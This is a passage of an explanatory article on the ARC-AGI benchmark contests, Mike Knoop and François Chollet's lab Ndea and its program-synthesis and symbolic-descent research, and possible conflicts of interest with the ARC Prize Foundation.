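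Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% did not count because entries had to be open-source and run offline.

Knoop had said the accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 was mostly a matter of engineering, and his forecast held up well, as the gap closed within a year. The efficiency gap also narrowed faster than his remarks suggested, because the winning systems ran on the contest's limited hardware. These systems are all open-source, so other researchers can examine how they did it. Interest also grew, with 8,466 teams entering the two contests, up from 1,455 in 2025, and researchers submitting 708 papers, up from 90.

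His caution about scientific discovery seems to have held up less well. In its December results, the foundation itself cited OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Knoop had predicted new scientific results, but not on this scale. He could still argue that these systems are not "highly efficient", or that solving a problem someone else posed is different from inventing a new way of thinking.

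The foundation now makes a similar distinction. It accepts that AI can work through open problems once people have stated them formally, and it is designing ARC-AGI-4 to test for what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. It aims to release the new version in the first quarter of 2027.

Critics can fairly object that the foundation sets a new test whenever AI passes the old one. Chollet's answer, which Knoop quoted in his 2025 review, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 may be hard to fit to that standard. Untrained people could solve the first three versions, but most people find it hard to come up with a genuinely new idea.

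## Ndea and Knoop's present roles

On January 15, 2025, Knoop and Chollet announced Ndea, a company that would try to build AGI itself. Chollet had recently left Google after ten years, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*. He thought Ndea had "a small but real chance" of creating AI that could learn at least as efficiently as people and keep improving.

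"Ndea" sounds like "idea" with an n. *Ndea*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, traces the name to two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). The founders link them to the two techniques they want to merge, deep learning and program synthesis. Their larger aim is to build a "factory" for scientific advances that would invent things and bring them to market. They expect AGI to help with known problems such as drug discovery and sustainable energy, but are more excited about discoveries nobody can yet imagine.

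The newsletter The Current reported that the founders did not disclose Ndea's funding at the launch. Ndea later joined Y Combinator's Winter 2026 batch, so Y Combinator probably owns a stake. Ndea does not appear to have named any other investors. Joining the batch was an unusual step for Knoop, because investors had valued his previous company, Zapier, at $5 billion.

By May 2026 the lab had 15 people. It hires remotely around the world, as Zapier does.

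### The research bet

Deep learning trains a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. This usually takes many examples, and the network works best on inputs that resemble them. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) illustrated this weakness with the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Someone who understands the cipher can decode any shift, but Chollet said that LLMs could decode only the shifts that often appear online.

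In program synthesis, a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples, then applies it to new cases. Suppose the computer has four operations for lists of numbers: sort from low to high, reverse, double every number, and remove the first number. The only example turns 3, 1, 2 into 6, 4, 2. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 three-step programs, so the computer can try them all. Three reproduce the example. Each sorts the list and later reverses it, and they differ only in when they double the numbers. All three therefore give the same answer for any other list, so one example is enough to find the true rule if it is among the 64 programs.

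Searching for programs is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If each step can be any of 20 operations, there are 20^8, or about 26 billion, eight-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about seven hours to try them all, six days for nine-step programs, and about four months for ten-step programs. A system with a wider range of abilities would need many more than 20 operations.

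Ndea wants to use deep learning to shorten the search. Researchers can train a network on problems with known solutions until it learns which operations tend to help with each kind of example. The network then ranks the operations at each step, and the search tries only the most promising. If it keeps three out of 20, the number of programs falls from 26 billion to 3^8, or 6,561. The computer runs each of these on the examples and discards any that fail, so a poor ranking can waste time but can't cause a failing program to be accepted.

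The network can still rule out the right program. If the correct operation is among its top three 90% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, the search keeps all eight correct operations only about 43% of the time. Keeping five operations per step would miss fewer solutions but leave 390,625 programs to test. The method therefore depends largely on the quality of the network's guidance.

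Chollet compared this guidance to a map of the Paris metro. A traveller with a map can see roughly which lines lead the right way and check only those, instead of trying route after route. He suggested that a network could make a similar map of possible programs, placing related ones close together. It could also map the grids in an ARC puzzle. The system would then draw a line from the input grid to the output grid and use the grids along it as clues to the intermediate steps. In another version of the combination, the network first turns a messy input, such as a picture, into distinct objects that a program can work with.

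The basic idea is older than Ndea. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) proposed a hybrid for jobs such as editing spreadsheets, because existing systems relied either on rules hand-written by experts or on models that needed huge amounts of data.

Researchers can also shorten the programs. DreamCoder, a system developed by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, saves useful combinations of operations as single new operations. In the list example, "sort, then reverse" could become "sort from high to low". If ten such additions brought the total to 30 operations and cut an eight-step program to four steps, the search would cover 810,000 programs instead of 26 billion. When Ellis appeared on the lab's podcast in April 2026, Ndea called him its most requested guest.

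### Symbolic descent

At its launch, Ndea described deep learning and program synthesis as equally important. By April 2026, Chollet described a more ambitious project, "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", which he called symbolic descent. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his interview on a Y Combinator podcast, explains it as a replacement for gradient descent that finds the shortest symbolic model of the data. A symbolic model here means something like a program or a set of equations, instead of millions of parameters.

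The preference for short models comes from a principle called minimum description length. A computer can store the first thousand even numbers as a long list or as the instruction "start at 2 and keep adding 2". The instruction is much shorter, and it also gives the number that comes after the list ends. A model that compresses its data this well has probably found a real pattern.

Finding such a model is hard because a small edit to a program can greatly change what it does. Replacing "sort" with "reverse", for example, can make a nearly correct program useless. In a neural network, by contrast, a tiny adjustment to the parameters usually changes the output only slightly, so training can follow a series of small improvements. Chollet has not publicly explained in any detail how symbolic descent overcomes the problem of abrupt changes in programs.

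Ndea apparently still uses neural networks to guide its search, though the finished model is symbolic. In February 2026 it advertised for someone with experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to work on "search guidance".

### The case for and against

Knoop based his argument for better guidance on a 2024 experiment in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC puzzle and tested them on the examples. This solved 43% of the puzzles. Steady gains in the score required multiplying the number of programs, and Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. He pointed out that people think of a couple of possible rules and check those.

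The early contests also gave the founders reason for confidence. Chollet said that the 2020 winners had all used program synthesis, and Knoop noted that the entries from that time could together solve nearly half the puzzles without any LLM. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists program synthesis guided by deep learning among the techniques behind that year's gains.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that searches for short programs without any neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. Combining the two systems raised the score on the contest leaderboard to 31.53%, which supports Ndea's view that program search and neural networks complement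 each other. That score is still far below the 91.25% that won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026. A version of AlexNot also rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements, a small example of the scientific work Ndea hopes to automate.

The strongest evidence against the bet is the progress of general-purpose models. In October 2024 Chollet said LLMs could not adapt to even slight novelty, and Knoop predicted that an outsider would beat ARC, "not a commercial lab training massive models". Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI's o3 passed 85%, though at far too high a cost for the contest. Knoop's estimate of 100 million programs also assumed that the model writing them would stay the same. A better model makes better first guesses, so it needs fewer attempts. Improvements in LLMs therefore supplied much of the guidance he thought was missing.

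General-purpose models can also do program synthesis. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, and Claude models using it scored about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers split the work into identifying the objects in the grid and then finding out how each action changes them. Chollet had suggested a similar division in 2024, but in this harness the same kind of model did both parts.

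GPT-6 Astra went further. ARC Prize reported that during the games the model built compact symbolic models of its surroundings, expressed their mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In one game, its notes listed the level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of several moving parts and the effect of each control.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbols as well as neural networks, considered this a vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked. He expected the system to do best where software can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Chollet similarly thinks coding agents succeed partly because automatic tests can check whether their code works.

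This objection also applies to program synthesis, because the search needs examples to test each program against. Ndea would have to show that its method works better when examples are few, noisy or hard to interpret. Astra's results support the founders' belief in symbolic descriptions, but they weaken the case for a separate lab to produce them, because an AI company got them from a general-purpose model. That fits the view Ndea attributed to most leading labs, that program synthesis is a small component of AGI.

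Ndea could still prove right about efficiency. If symbolic descent works, it should need much less training data and computing power than a model like Astra, and people could read the programs it finds. Chollet put the chance that symbolic descent will succeed at around 10 to 15%, according to Summify. Success would be so valuable that those odds could justify a 15-person lab while most of the industry works on something else, but not moving most AI research to the same approach.

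### What Ndea has released

Ndea has published very little. As of December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, it does not appear to have released a model, a product or a benchmark score. Its posts from January to early June 2026 mostly promoted *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast in which researchers discuss their papers.

The podcast at least shows which ideas interest the lab. One episode covered PoE-World, a method that models an environment with many small programs, each describing one cause and effect, instead of a single large model. In another, Ndea researcher Céline Hocquette discussed a paper on making program synthesis more efficient by representing a problem differently. It is unclear whether she did that work at the lab.

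The founders have compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Ndea has not yet shown a similar result. Young research labs often keep their work private, so the lack of public results does not mean the research is failing, but outsiders have no good way to judge Ndea's progress.

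### Knoop's current positions

Knoop's exact title at Ndea is uncertain. A 2025 podcast introduced him as chief executive, but his own profile in June 2026 listed him as co-founder. Y Combinator listed him and Chollet each as "Founder" in May. He could hold both titles, and Ndea has not announced a change. Chollet has been the main public voice on the lab's research.

As of June 2026, the team list on ARC Prize's *A North Star for AGI* named Knoop as a co-founder and board member of the ARC Prize Foundation. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation* confirmed in August that he was still on the board.

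He also remains connected to Zapier. In March 2026 the foundation's donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, listed his affiliations as Ndea and Zapier. Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Mike Knoop*, places him on Zapier's board, where he sat with Foster and Helmig in the company's earlier years. He is probably still a director, but the biography is undated, so this is not certain.

### Keeping the lab and the benchmark apart

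Knoop and Chollet run Ndea, which is trying to build AGI, and help govern the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures progress towards AGI. They hold two of the three board seats shown on the foundation's team list, and Kamradt holds the third. AI Engineer reported in August 2026 that Ndea had also given the foundation $2 million, twice as much as Elon Musk's AI company xAI and equal to the foundation's total prize offer for 2026.

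This creates several possible conflicts of interest. Chollet created the benchmark, so if Ndea announced a high score, other labs could reasonably ask whether his knowledge of the private puzzles had helped. The founders could also favour tests that suit program synthesis, even unintentionally. The foundation's message that AGI requires more than scaling up existing models is also close to Ndea's pitch to investors and recruits.

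The foundation calls itself independent, and its conflict-of-interest rule offers some protection. The rule would exclude Chollet and Knoop from decisions about Ndea, leaving Kamradt as the only board member able to take part. It would help less with benchmark design, because a decision about which abilities to test affects every lab.

Donors are supposed to have no say over what the foundation tests, but on its donation page in March 2026 it offered selected donors places on advisory groups that would contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks. It also said that major contributors might be invited to join the board. Neither Ndea nor the foundation appears to have explained publicly how these arrangements apply to Ndea, or who would oversee a test of Ndea's software.

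So far the foundation has not obviously favoured the lab. It promptly published the excellent results of OpenAI's models, which weakened the argument for Ndea's approach. Ndea has not announced an ARC score of its own, and doing so would be a harder test of the foundation's impartiality.
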